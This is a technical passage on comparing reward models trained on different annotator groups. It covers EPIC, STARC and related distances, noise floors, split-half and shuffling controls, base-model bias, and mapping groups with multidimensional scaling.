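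A and B are 0.71 apart, the same as two unrelated models. But they are far from unrelated: they agree completely on the first prompt and disagree completely on the second. To find out where a distance comes from, a researcher can divide each model's centred scores by their standard deviation, giving standardised scores $z_A$ and $z_B$. The squared distance is then

$$D^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} \times \text{average of } (z_A - z_B)^2,$$

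which splits into a contribution from each prompt. For A and B, the second prompt contributes everything. For B and C it contributes 80%. A list of the prompts that contribute most would be a useful companion to any distance between two groups.

The example also shows how loose the regret bound can be. If a chatbot always wrote C's favourite answer, it would lose 1 point by A's scores on the first prompt and nothing on the second, an average of 0.5. Here $K$ is 3, because the chatbot always writes one answer while the evaluation set spreads its weight over three. Using A's centred scores, the bound is $16 \times 3 \times 0.82 \times 0.35 \approx 14$, which rules out nothing because the worst possible average loss is 2. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance approaches 0, but the bound is too loose to predict regret usefully at a distance of 0.35.

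### Comparing rankings instead

The last two rows of the table ignore the size of the scores. They are the same measure in different units. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that Kendall's tau is twice the share of pairs ranked the same way, minus 1. For reward models, each pair should be two answers to the same prompt, since the order of answers to different prompts means nothing.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used tau to compare ten public reward models. Each model scored more than 7,000 possible answers to the question of what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, and "Sports bra" came first for another. The average tau between two models was 0.55, so on average two models ranked about 22% of pairs of answers in opposite order.

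Nobody had trained these models to represent different groups, yet they disagreed considerably because they differed in developer, size, base model and other ways. Group reward models that share a base model and training settings should differ less for such reasons, though finding out how much less requires measuring the noise floor.

An advantage of comparing rankings is that a few extreme scores can't dominate the result. Suppose two models score two answers to each of 100 prompts. On 99 prompts both prefer the same answer by 1 point, and on the last they prefer opposite answers by 10 points. They rank only 1% of the pairs differently, but their EPIC distance is 0.71, about the same as for two uncorrelated models. EPIC multiplies the two models' gaps on each prompt, so the last prompt counts for 100 and slightly outweighs the other 99, which count for 1 each.

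Weighting one prompt much more heavily than the others might be appropriate if that prompt is about abortion and the others are about recipes, but it would be a serious mistake if the prompt contained a formatting error that one model handled strangely.

Rankings have a weakness as a basis for comparison because every reversal counts equally, however small the difference in scores. If one model scores answer A 0.01 points above answer B and the other scores B 0.01 points above A, the pair counts as a full disagreement, although both models give the two answers practically the same score. Training noise will produce many such reversals when answers are similar.

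Dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation gives all prompts equal weight, but it also magnifies differences on prompts where a model scores the answers almost equally. It seems best to report the EPIC distance alongside the share of answer pairs that the models rank in opposite order, and to look at individual prompts whenever the two measures lead to different conclusions.

### DARD, STARC and sparse coverage

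Later work has criticised EPIC on several grounds. The first is that its canonical form averages over random combinations of states, including transitions that can't occur, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function wasn't trained on such transitions, so the scores it gives them are close to arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that uses a model of the environment to sample plausible next states. DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC in two simulations, one with several moving agents and one with a robotic arm. However, it is less robust than EPIC to changes in how the environment works.

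Skalse and colleagues object to EPIC's guarantees. They want a distance to be *sound*, meaning that a small distance guarantees low regret, and *complete*, meaning that a large distance implies that high regret is possible. They measure regret relative to the difference between the best and worst achievable outcomes, because losing 1 point is serious if only 1 point was at stake.

EPIC fails both tests. Its bound depends on the overall size of the rewards, which can be very large even when the agent's choices make almost no difference to the outcome. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

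STARC is a family of distances that treats two reward functions as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 for reaching them are worth the same on average as rewards of 1 and 1. STARC removes differences like this, along with those due to potential shaping, then divides what remains of each reward function by its size and measures how far apart the results are.

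In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, distance correlated with regret at 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and at 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC. In a larger simulated task, however, sampling error led to an estimated distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0. The estimate for exact opposites was 1.71. The estimated distances were still in a sensible order, although their values were unreliable.

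The third criticism concerns missing data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) consider cases where a researcher knows the reward only for observed moves. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one square to another, but an agent that takes single steps can make fewer than 400 of them.

EPIC's averages assume a nearly complete set of moves. In a small demonstration, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared reward functions that should all have had the same canonical form. The results matched when every move was observed, but had a standard deviation of 2.8 when a third of the moves were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing. The researchers' own distance, SRRD, adds further correction terms and averages over the moves that the data contain.

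These refinements make almost no difference when the reward models score a single answer to a prompt. Every extra term in the canonical forms of DARD and SRRD involves a later state and has a factor of $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0$ both reduce to subtracting the prompt's mean score. The main STARC version subtracts the average score that a fixed policy would earn on the prompt, which is also a mean over answers. If the researcher also uses the same answers and measure of size for both distances, the STARC distance is exactly twice the EPIC distance.

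The objections to EPIC's guarantees mostly don't apply here either. After centring, the distance is 0 only if one model's scores are a positive multiple of the other's, and two such models rank all policies the same way. A reward model can score any text, so the researcher can avoid missing data by having every model score every answer in the evaluation set.

The refinements could matter for whole conversations, where the chatbot's answer influences what the user writes next. Applying EPIC there would mean scoring impossible conversations, such as a question about tax followed by the fourth turn of a discussion about grief. DARD would avoid most of these but would require a model of how users reply. A simpler approach is to treat the conversation so far as the prompt and compare the reward models only on possible next answers.

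### The evaluation set decides the answer

The choice of prompts affects the distances far more than the choice between EPIC and STARC. If all groups want the same pancake recipe, adding pancake prompts brings every pair of models closer. Suppose two models agree perfectly except on a share $q$ of the prompts, which are contested, and that their scores are equally spread out on both kinds of prompt. Then

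$$D_{\text{all prompts}} = \sqrt{q}\; D_{\text{contested prompts}}.$$

Two reward models that are unrelated on contested prompts have a distance of 0.71 on those prompts. Their distance over the whole evaluation set falls to 0.22 if 10% of the prompts are contested, and to 0.07 if 1% are. It falls further if the answers to uncontroversial prompts vary a lot in quality, because reward models then give those answers very different scores. If the score gaps are three times as large on uncontroversial prompts as on contested ones, the 0.22 becomes 0.08.

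In the worked example, adding eight prompts on which A, B and C agree perfectly (each using its own scale) reduces the distances from 0.71, 0.35 and 0.79 to 0.32, 0.16 and 0.35. B and C are now as close as A and C were before, although no model has changed. A distance of 0.35 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the models scored, and distances from studies with different evaluation sets are not comparable.

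In this case all three distances shrink by the same factor, so a map would keep its shape, although differences could become too small to distinguish from noise. Changing the mix of contested topics also changes the map's shape. If the example contained two prompts like the second one instead of one, the A–B distance would rise from 0.71 to 0.82, while the A–C distance would fall from 0.35 to 0.29. An evaluation set filled with religious questions will produce large distances between religious and secular groups, while one filled with questions about taxes may produce a quite different map.

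An evaluation set can also miss a disagreement entirely. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* shows this with a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one spot in the maze, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. Agents that moved at random rarely reached that spot, and expert agents had no reason to go there.

The Mirage reward was 0.017 from the true reward when the distance was measured on the movements of random agents, and 0.00005 when it was measured on those of experts. Yet an agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst rewards in the test. The distance was large, at 0.40, only when it was measured on a mixture of random and expert movements. Reward models for two annotator groups could likewise give similar scores on thousands of everyday prompts but differ sharply in how they score replies to a bereaved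 user.

Which answers to include depends on the purpose. One aim is to predict how chatbots trained on the two models would differ. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a bound for this setting. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on one reward model and a user judges it by another. The loss compared with training on the user's own reward model is at most

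$$\text{constant} \times \text{standard deviation of the user's scores} \times \text{typical difference between the two models' scores},$$

where the last two factors refer to answers written by the language model before this training. This is a reason to sample prompts from real use and answers from the language model that the developer intends to train. The constant depends on how hard the training pushes. The same paper shows that errors in a reward model have an exponentially growing effect as the penalty for drifting from the original model gets weaker, so agreement on typical answers is less reassuring if the training is aggressive.

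To map values, it is better to use contested prompts with answers that express clearly different values. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling often fails to produce such answers.

A sensible compromise is to build both kinds of evaluation set and report the distances for each separately, breaking down the contested set by topic. The researcher should fix the prompts in both sets before computing any distances, exclude prompts used in training, and avoid drawing mainly from one group.

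### What the distance leaves out

A distance measures how much two groups' reward models differ, but not in what way. To learn that one group prefers religious comfort and another secular comfort, somebody has to read the prompts that contribute most to the distance. Removing each prompt's mean also hides differences in how strict the groups are overall, which matter for safety ratings like those in DICES.

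The most serious loss is information about how strongly a group feels. On the first prompt, A scores the answers 2, 1 and 0, while B scores them 10, 6 and 2. Their distance on that prompt alone is 0, because B's gaps are all four times A's. But A predicts that 73% of its group prefer the first answer to the second, while B predicts that 98% of its group do.

Chatbots trained on the two models would also behave differently. If all three answers were equally likely before training and $\beta = 1$, the chatbot trained on A would write the first answer 67% of the time and the one trained on B 98%. Multiplying all scores by 4 has the same effect as making $\beta$ four times as large, so a developer could cancel the difference by adjusting $\beta$. Without that adjustment, two reward models at distance 0 can produce noticeably different chatbots.

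EPIC discards only the overall scale of preferences and keeps their relative strength across prompts. Suppose two models score the same answer higher on each of two prompts, the first model by 1 point and then 4, the second by 4 points and then 1. A comparison of rankings would find no difference between them, but their EPIC distance is 0.51, because the first model's group cares more about the second prompt and the other group cares more about the first.

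If the models share a base model and training settings, a researcher can recover some of the lost information by comparing how spread out their centred scores are. B's standard deviation is four times A's. Another option is to compare the predicted choices directly, by averaging over all pairs of answers the difference between the two models' probabilities:

$$D_P = \text{average of } \big|\sigma(g_A) - \sigma(g_B)\big|.$$

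This distance is also a pseudometric that ignores the constant per prompt, but it keeps the scale and is easy to interpret. In the worked example, it gives 49 percentage points for A–B, 13 for A–C and 56 for B–C. It ranks the pairs in the same order as EPIC, but on the first prompt alone it separates A and B by 21 points, where EPIC gives 0. The drawback is that it also picks up differences in scale that come from careless annotators or unequal training.

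Annotators' choices show which reply they preferred but not how strongly, so no distance between the reward models can recover strength of feeling. A large gap between the rewards for two replies means that nearly everyone in the group chose the same one. If all members slightly prefer a cheerful tone, the reward model learns a large gap. If 60% mildly prefer one reply to a bereaved user and the other 40% find it deeply hurtful, the model learns a small gap in favour of the hurtful reply.

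In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer preference strength from other signals, such as how long an annotator takes to choose. Quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences, but some people are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by the same annotator. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. It is less certain how well the method works with real response times, because the experiments with language models used agreement between annotators instead.

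The same paper proposes a way to check whether a model has learned the strength of preferences, separately from their direction. The method correlates the absolute sizes of two models' score gaps. A high correlation means the models agree on which choices matter more. For the gaps within prompts in the worked example, the correlation is 1.00 for A and B, which rank half of the pairs oppositely, and 0.25 for A and C, which rank nearly all pairs the same way.

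## Separating disagreement from noise and artefacts

Two reward models trained on the same judgements still score answers differently, so a distance between two groups' models doesn't by itself show that the groups disagree. To be evidence of disagreement, the distance has to exceed the noise floor, which is the distance that would appear even if the groups held the same values. The noise floor depends on the size of the groups, the base model and the evaluation set, so researchers can't reuse an estimate from another study and have to train extra models to make their own.

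### Same judgements, different scores

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same set of roughly 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The models then scored the answers in four subsets of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, on a scale from 1 to 20. The table shows how much the ten models' scores for the same answer varied, and how much the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer varied.

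| Variance across the ten models | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer's score, mean | 4.22 | 4.95 | 5.56 | 4.71 |
| Preferred answer's score, median | 3.81 | 4.53 | 5.14 | 4.44 |
| Score gap, mean | 2.37 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.09 |
| Score gap, median | 1.38 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points. Much of that comes from some models scoring everything higher than others, which the EPIC distance ignores. But the gap between the two answers' scores also varied across models, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for a typical Chat pair and 0.1 for a typical Reasoning pair. A noise floor measured on one kind of prompt could therefore be badly wrong for another. The small Reasoning figure is hard to interpret because the models may have agreed closely or may have given both answers nearly the same score.

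The ten models also had more in common than their training data. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one reward model, then froze all of it except the output layer, or head. They added nine more heads and trained all ten. The models therefore used identical features and differed only in how they weighted them, so fully separate models could disagree in more ways. On the other hand, the new heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the variation may remain from their random starting weights.

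*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained five times with different seeds, the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011, but its score on the Ties subset, which depends on subtle differences between answers, varied by 0.072. Five runs with the same seed varied by 0.008 on that subset, so nearly all of the variation came from the seed rather than the hardware.

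An older experiment shows that models can have similar accuracy on familiar data and still disagree elsewhere. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On a dataset of helpful chatbot answers, the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

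The models then picked the best of 16 new answers to each prompt. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, at every model size. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more. In a separate test on summaries of Reddit posts, the reward models agreed less when they scored new summaries from a language model trained on one of them. Equal accuracy on held-out pairs therefore does not guarantee a small distance, and researchers need to measure the noise floor on the same evaluation set as the distances between groups.

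### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models also inherit some biases from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world. When the question was about the best thing, models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

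To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap shrank with more data but became small only at roughly 100,000 pairs.

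That figure is not a safe threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after about 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. The controlled runs used small models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and tested only these two kinds of value, so removing other inherited leanings may take more or less data.

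Annotator groups have far fewer pairs than this. The right-leaning Americans in Community Alignment would supply about 23,000, so a reward model trained on their choices would probably still be strongly influenced by its base model. The same is true of the left-leaning group's model.

### Two errors that work in opposite directions

Noise makes groups look further apart than they are, while a shared base model can make them look closer together. Suppose that the true preferences of two groups have a correlation of 0.50, and that each group's centred preference scores have a variance of 1. Training and the luck of recruitment add independent noise with a variance of 0.5 to each model. The base model adds a leaning with a variance of 1, which is the same in both models and unrelated to what either group wants. The correlation between the two models is then

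$$\rho = \frac{0.50 + 1}{1 + 1 + 0.5} = 0.60.$$

| What the scores contain | Correlation between the groups' models | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Preferences and noise | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Preferences and the base model's leaning | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The last distance is close to the true one only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

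Noise distorts distances most for small groups. With this much noise and no leaning from the base model, two groups with identical preferences would be 0.41 apart. If one of them had only a quarter of the data, and therefore about four times the noise variance, the distance would be 0.51, and that group would look distinctive on a map just because it had less data.

Occhipinti and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared how well language models matched the ratings of different demographic groups, because some groups had several annotators per item and others had only one. When they kept one random annotation per group for each item, most of the gaps between groups shrank. For language models without instruction tuning, the gaps shrank substantially and a few changed sign.

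The base model's influence is harder to notice because it looks like agreement. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several reward models that all gave a high score to a long-winded reply that didn't address the user's request. A shared base can also exaggerate the difference between groups when one has much more data than the other, since the larger group's model moves further from the base model. This is another reason to cut all groups to the same size first.

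### The controls, step by step

The simplest control is to train each group's model several times on the same data with different seeds. The distances between these runs show how much distance can arise from the choice of seed alone. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports such a test for language models trained on eleven mixtures of partisan data. A score for agreement with Democrats typically varied between seeds by 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training method.

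Averaging over seeds removes much of this noise. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), some language models showed almost no cognitive bias with one seed and a strong bias with another, but averaging over three seeds gave a stable pattern. A researcher can standardise the scores from each run of a group's reward model and average them across runs before computing distances.

Retraining with different seeds doesn't capture the variation that comes from which people happened to take part. To include it, the researcher splits each group's annotators at random into two halves, keeping all of one person's choices in the same half, then trains a model on each half and measures the distance between the two models. Both halves represent the same group, so any distance between them is noise. The comparison between groups should also use models trained on halves, pairing each half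 of group A with each half of group B and averaging the four correlations. Models trained on whole groups would be less noisy, so the distance between halves would overstate their noise.

Next comes a shuffling test. The researcher pools the annotators of both groups, deals them at random into two pseudo-groups of the same size as the real ones, trains a model on each and records the distance. Many repetitions show what distances arise when group membership means nothing. GRASP does the same with raw ratings, but here every shuffle means training new models. If $k$ out of $N$ shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

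$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1},$$

so a result of 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. Seven groups have 21 distances, and about one of them would pass that test by chance. To prevent this, the researcher can shuffle all seven groups together, record the largest of the 21 distances each time, and trust a real distance only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) uses 10,000 shuffles to test whether language models exaggerate how alike the members of a demographic group are. That many is affordable when each shuffle only rearranges existing answers.

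Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, provide a precedent for shuffling people between groups and retraining. They trained a network to predict which online comments each of 5,002 American annotators would call toxic. One version had an extra layer for each demographic group. A control version had the same layers but assigned annotators to groups at random, keeping the groups' relative sizes. The network predicted no better with real groups than with random ones. For men, it scored 67.7 out of 100 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For the 23 non-binary annotators, it scored 56.8 with real groups and 58.0 with random ones, but these scores varied by more than 7 points between runs.

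Without the random-group control, a researcher could easily have attributed to demographics a difference that random groups produce just as well. The result doesn't show that the demographic groups agreed about toxicity, because the network also had a separate layer for every annotator, which left little for a group layer to add.

When annotators are shuffled into pseudo-groups to estimate the noise floor, all of each person's labels have to move together. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) instead swaps annotators' identities separately within each item, which keeps the mix of items fixed and works well for testing whether individuals have consistent habits. In a test of groups, this would scatter each person's habits across the pseudo-groups, where they would average out and make the noise floor too low.

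A clear result shows only that something about the two groups' data differs. If one group asked more about politics or joined in a later recruitment wave, shuffling people between the groups also mixes the topics and waves. The real groups can then differ more than the shuffled ones even if their values are the same. Swapping only people from the same wave who judged similar prompts removes part of this problem. Cross-tests on held-out pairs are still needed to check for shortcuts, such as a preference for one system's style.

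The last control is to repeat the whole comparison on several base models from different families. Each distance should be measured between reward models with the same base, for example between Llama-based models for left-leaning and right-leaning Americans, and then between Gemma-based models for the same two groups. If the distance between the groups exceeds the noise on every base, the bias of one base is unlikely to explain it.

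The base models should also be about equally good at learning preferences, since a weak one adds noise. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 base models on the same data. Replacing Llama with the best base model of similar size improved RewardBench performance by 3% to 14%.

### Correcting for unreliability

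Split halves also make it possible to estimate what the distance would be without noise. The correlation between the models of a group's two halves is called the group's reliability. Let $\rho_{AB}$ be the correlation between half-sized models of different groups, and $\rho_{AA}$ and $\rho_{BB}$ the two reliabilities. The correction for consistency used earlier on the raw ratings of men and women in DICES-350 then works for models too:

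$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{\rho_{AA}\,\rho_{BB}}}.$$

Suppose the correlation between groups is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.65. The corrected correlation is $0.60/\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.65} \approx 0.889$, and the EPIC distance falls from 0.45 to 0.24. The two halves of group A are 0.39 apart and those of group B are 0.42 apart, so the raw distance of 0.45 between the groups is barely above the noise floor.

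If the 0.60 came from models trained on whole groups, correcting it with reliabilities from models trained on half of each group would overcorrect, because those reliabilities would be too low. A standard adjustment, the Spearman-Brown formula, estimates the reliability for twice the data as $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. This raises the reliabilities to 0.82 and 0.79, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.74 and a distance of 0.36 instead of 0.24. The formula was made for averages of test scores and is only approximate for reward models, so it is safer to use models trained on half of each group for the between-group correlation as well.

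The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. If group B's reliability were 0.50 instead of 0.65, the corrected correlation would be 1.01, which is impossible. Such a result means that the data show no difference between the groups, though one may still exist. Repeating the calculation with a different tenth of the annotators left out each time shows roughly how much the result depends on particular people. Corrected distances can also violate the triangle inequality, so a researcher should report them alongside the raw ones.

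### When the errors are not independent

The correction assumes that the errors in one model are unrelated to those in the others, which is false when the models share a base model. In the earlier example with both noise and a base leaning, two halves of the same group have a correlation of $(1+1)/2.5 = 0.80$, partly because they share the leaning. The corrected correlation between groups is $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$, which gives a distance of 0.35. The true distance is 0.50 and the uncorrected one was 0.45. The correction made the estimate worse because it removed the noise, which had increased the distance, but not the shared leaning, which had reduced it.

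One way to avoid this error is to train the two halves on different base models. If the leanings of Llama and Gemma were unrelated and equally strong, a Llama reward model trained on half of group A and a Gemma reward model trained on half of group B would have a correlation of $0.50/2.5 = 0.20$. Two halves of the same group would have a correlation of $1/2.5 = 0.40$. The corrected correlation would then be $0.20/0.40 = 0.50$, the correct value. In practice, base models learn from much of the same text, so their leanings overlap and some of the error remains. Gemma and Qwen, for example, both lean toward words about relationships. Correlations this low are also hard to estimate precisely.

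Errors can also be correlated when two measurements use the same answers. *Poolwise* (2026) compares reward models' average score for each prompt with the average human rating. In HelpSteer2, a dataset with two answers per prompt, the correlation was 0.36 to 0.55 when both averages covered the same two answers, but close to zero when the models scored one answer and the humans rated the other. The higher correlations therefore reflected the particular answers rather than anything stable about the prompts. Human ratings of the two answers had a correlation of −0.10, so the prompts probably had no stable effect on those ratings.

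A group's reliability can also be inflated if both halves of the group judge the same pairs of answers, because the two models may both learn the same quirks, such as liking a phrase that happened to appear in many good answers. With enough data, the researcher can divide the prompts as well as the people, so that the two halves share neither. Comparisons between groups need the same separation.

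Some errors affect both halves of one group but not the other group. For instance, if everyone in group A joined in the same recruitment wave, the wave affects both halves of A equally. Group A then looks reliable, and the correction treats the effect of the wave as real disagreement. Only better-matched data can fix this error.

### Training only the output head

These controls take a lot of computing. For two groups, ten random splits require 40 models and 99 shuffles require another 198. Repeating this with three base models brings the total to 714, not counting repeated seeds. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, one complete reward model took 51 hours to train on four GPUs, while ten output heads on the frozen network took 7 hours.

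Researchers can reduce computation further by calculating the frozen network's features $\phi(x,y)$ once for every answer and storing them. The score is then $w^\top \phi(x,y)$, and minimising the Bradley-Terry loss becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the differences $\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$. A network of that size leaves only about 2,000 weights to fit, so hundreds of shuffles become practical. Adding a small penalty on large weights gives the problem a single best solution, so different seeds lead to the same model. The remaining differences between split halves then come from the annotators and the pairs they judged.

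The frozen network must not have been trained on the groups' own judgements; otherwise every half and pseudo-group would share information from all the others. Models that differ only in their heads also can't disagree about anything the features leave out, so they may understate both the noise and the real disagreement. A noise floor measured with heads therefore applies only to distances measured with heads. A sensible plan is to run the shuffling test with heads, then train complete models for the real groups and a few split halves. If the complete models don't place the same groups far apart as the heads did, the shuffling test is a poor guide to the complete models.

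## Drawing the map and reading it

Seven groups produce 21 distances, which are hard to take in as a table. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) plots each reward model as a point and moves the points until the gaps between them match the measured distances as closely as possible.

The models A, B and C from the earlier example had EPIC distances of 0.71 (A–B), 0.35 (A–C) and 0.79 (B–C). Three points can match three distances exactly if the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. If A is at (0, 0) and B is at (0.71, 0), C goes at (0, 0.35), directly above A, because $0.71^2 + 0.35^2 \approx 0.79^2$.

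With more groups, an exact match on a flat page is usually impossible. Stress measures how bad the mismatch is. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the measured distance between groups $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is their distance on the page, one common version is

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (\delta_{ij} - d_{ij})^2}{\sum \delta_{ij}^2}},$$

where the sums run over all pairs of groups. A perfect map has a stress of 0. The software often starts from random positions and shifts the points until the stress stops falling.

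### What a flat page distorts

Suppose four groups are all 1.00 apart. In three dimensions they could sit at the corners of a pyramid with equal edges, but no flat map can keep all six distances equal. The closest arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as its sides, so two of the six pairs look 41% farther apart than the other four. The software's starting point alone determines which pairs end up on the diagonals, so a second run may make different groups look farthest apart.

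More groups make the problem worse:

| Groups, all 1.00 apart | Arrangement on the page | Nearest pair on the page | Farthest pair on the page | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Triangle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | Square | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Ring | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.29 |
| 7 | Hexagon with one group in the middle | 0.68 | 1.35 | 0.29 |

The two drawings of seven groups fit the data equally well. In the hexagon, the group in the middle looks moderate and close to all the others, but in the data it is no closer to them than they are to one another, and any of the seven could have been drawn there.

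Distances could realistically all be about equal. This would happen if all the groups held the same values and each model had its own independent training noise, because every distance would then be about as large as the noise floor. MDS would still place some groups close together and others far apart. A researcher can guard against this by comparing the map's stress with the value for equally distant groups. A map of seven groups with a stress near 0.29 deserves little trust. Printing the distances next to the map also lets readers check any pair that looks surprisingly close or far apart.

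The axes have no meaning of their own, because MDS matches only distances, and rotating or flipping the map doesn't change the stress. If the religious groups are on the left, that may suggest an axis from religious to secular, but the researcher has to test it. One way is to check how well the two map coordinates predict an outside measure, such as each group's average answer to a survey question about religion. With only seven groups, this is a weak test. Two coordinates would explain a third of the variation in a completely random measure on average, and they would have to explain about 78% to pass a conventional significance test. Someone who tries several measures will probably find one that appears to fit.

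### The closest published map

The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues is the closest published work to such a map. It maps ten released reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, rather than annotator groups. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or piece of text that the model handles as one unit. The Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and the Llama 3 models about 128,000. They then compared the models' rankings with Kendall's tau and plotted the result with MDS. Models of similar size, or with the same base model or developer, tended to lie close together.

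To find out what the clusters reflected, they went back to the full table of correlations. They built a second table for each possible explanation and checked how well it predicted the correlations. The table for base model, for example, had a 1 for each pair of models that shared a base model and a 0 for each pair that didn't. In a later paper, Christian and colleagues estimated that base model can account for 27% of the variance in token rankings.

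That share overlaps with what other factors explain. When the 2025 analysis also included developer, size and rank on the RewardBench leaderboard, rank accounted for nearly all of the effect. The best combination of factors explained 80% of the variance, with a coefficient of 0.69 for rank and only 0.05 for base model. But these factors are hard to separate with ten models, because the three largest Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th. The 80% may also be inflated. The paper describes using the flattened table of correlations, and if that table included each model's perfect correlation with itself, those ten guaranteed matches would have improved the fit.

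The distance between two models also depends on which answers they score. Most tokens, such as word fragments, computer code and blank space, are answers no chatbot would give when asked for the greatest thing ever. One Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to bits of code, while a Gemma model by the same developer gave its lowest mostly to slurs and words about violence. Part of the distance between them therefore comes from how they rank answers that would never come up.

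Researchers could apply the same kind of analysis to annotator groups. One table could mark which groups share a language, another which groups joined in the same recruitment wave, and a third how similar the groups' answers are in a values survey. If the recruitment table predicts the distances better than the values table does, the map probably doesn't show value disagreement.

### Which prompts produce a distance

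Splitting the squared EPIC distance by prompt shows which prompts produce a map's layout, which the map alone doesn't show. In the example with three models, all of the A–B distance came from the second prompt and all of the A–C distance from the first, so the map's horizontal direction represents disagreement about the second prompt and its vertical direction represents disagreement about the first.

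With real models, noise adds to every prompt's contribution, so some prompts at the top of a long list will be there by luck. To check for this, the researcher can train separate models on random halves of each group. For each answer, let $u_1$ be the difference between the standardised scores of the first halves' models, $z_{A1} - z_{B1}$, and $u_2$ the same difference for the second halves. The researcher uses the product $u_1 u_2$ instead of a square. If the groups really disagree about the answer, both differences should have the same sign. Independent noise makes the product negative as often as positive, so it averages out. Differences of 1.2 and 1.0 give a product of 1.20, while 1.5 and −0.1 give −0.15. Squaring the average difference would have given 1.21 and 0.49, making the second answer look like a real disagreement.

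Once the prompts are known, somebody has to read the answers that each model scores higher than the other does. Christian and colleagues did something similar in their later paper to find out how Llama and Gemma differ before any reward training. If the two language models give an answer the probabilities $q$ and $p$, the difference $\log q - \log p$ acts like a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very unlikely tokens can produce huge differences, so the researchers weighted each one by its average probability:

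$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

They tested this by training a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The weighted score recovered those words better than any alternative they tried. When they compared small versions of Llama and Gemma on the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" leaned most strongly toward Llama. "Love" leaned strongly toward Gemma, but the token that leaned most strongly that way was a pair of asterisks, which marks bold text. Formatting could likewise be the largest contributor to a distance between two groups' reward models.

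The same paper shows how to check whether a difference in word rankings reflects values. Using a dictionary of moral terms, Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. If these differences reflect values, they should reverse when the question is about the worst thing ever. The difference for care words did reverse, but the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity words stayed the same, so the models may favour or avoid those words whatever the question. An evaluation set for annotator groups could include reversed prompts to make the same check.

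### Uncertainty and spread

A single point makes a group's position look more certain than it is. The simplest remedy is to plot the two half-group models as separate points and join them with a line. In the earlier example of split halves, the line within each group would be nearly as long as the gap between the groups, so readers could see that the gap is not a clear result.

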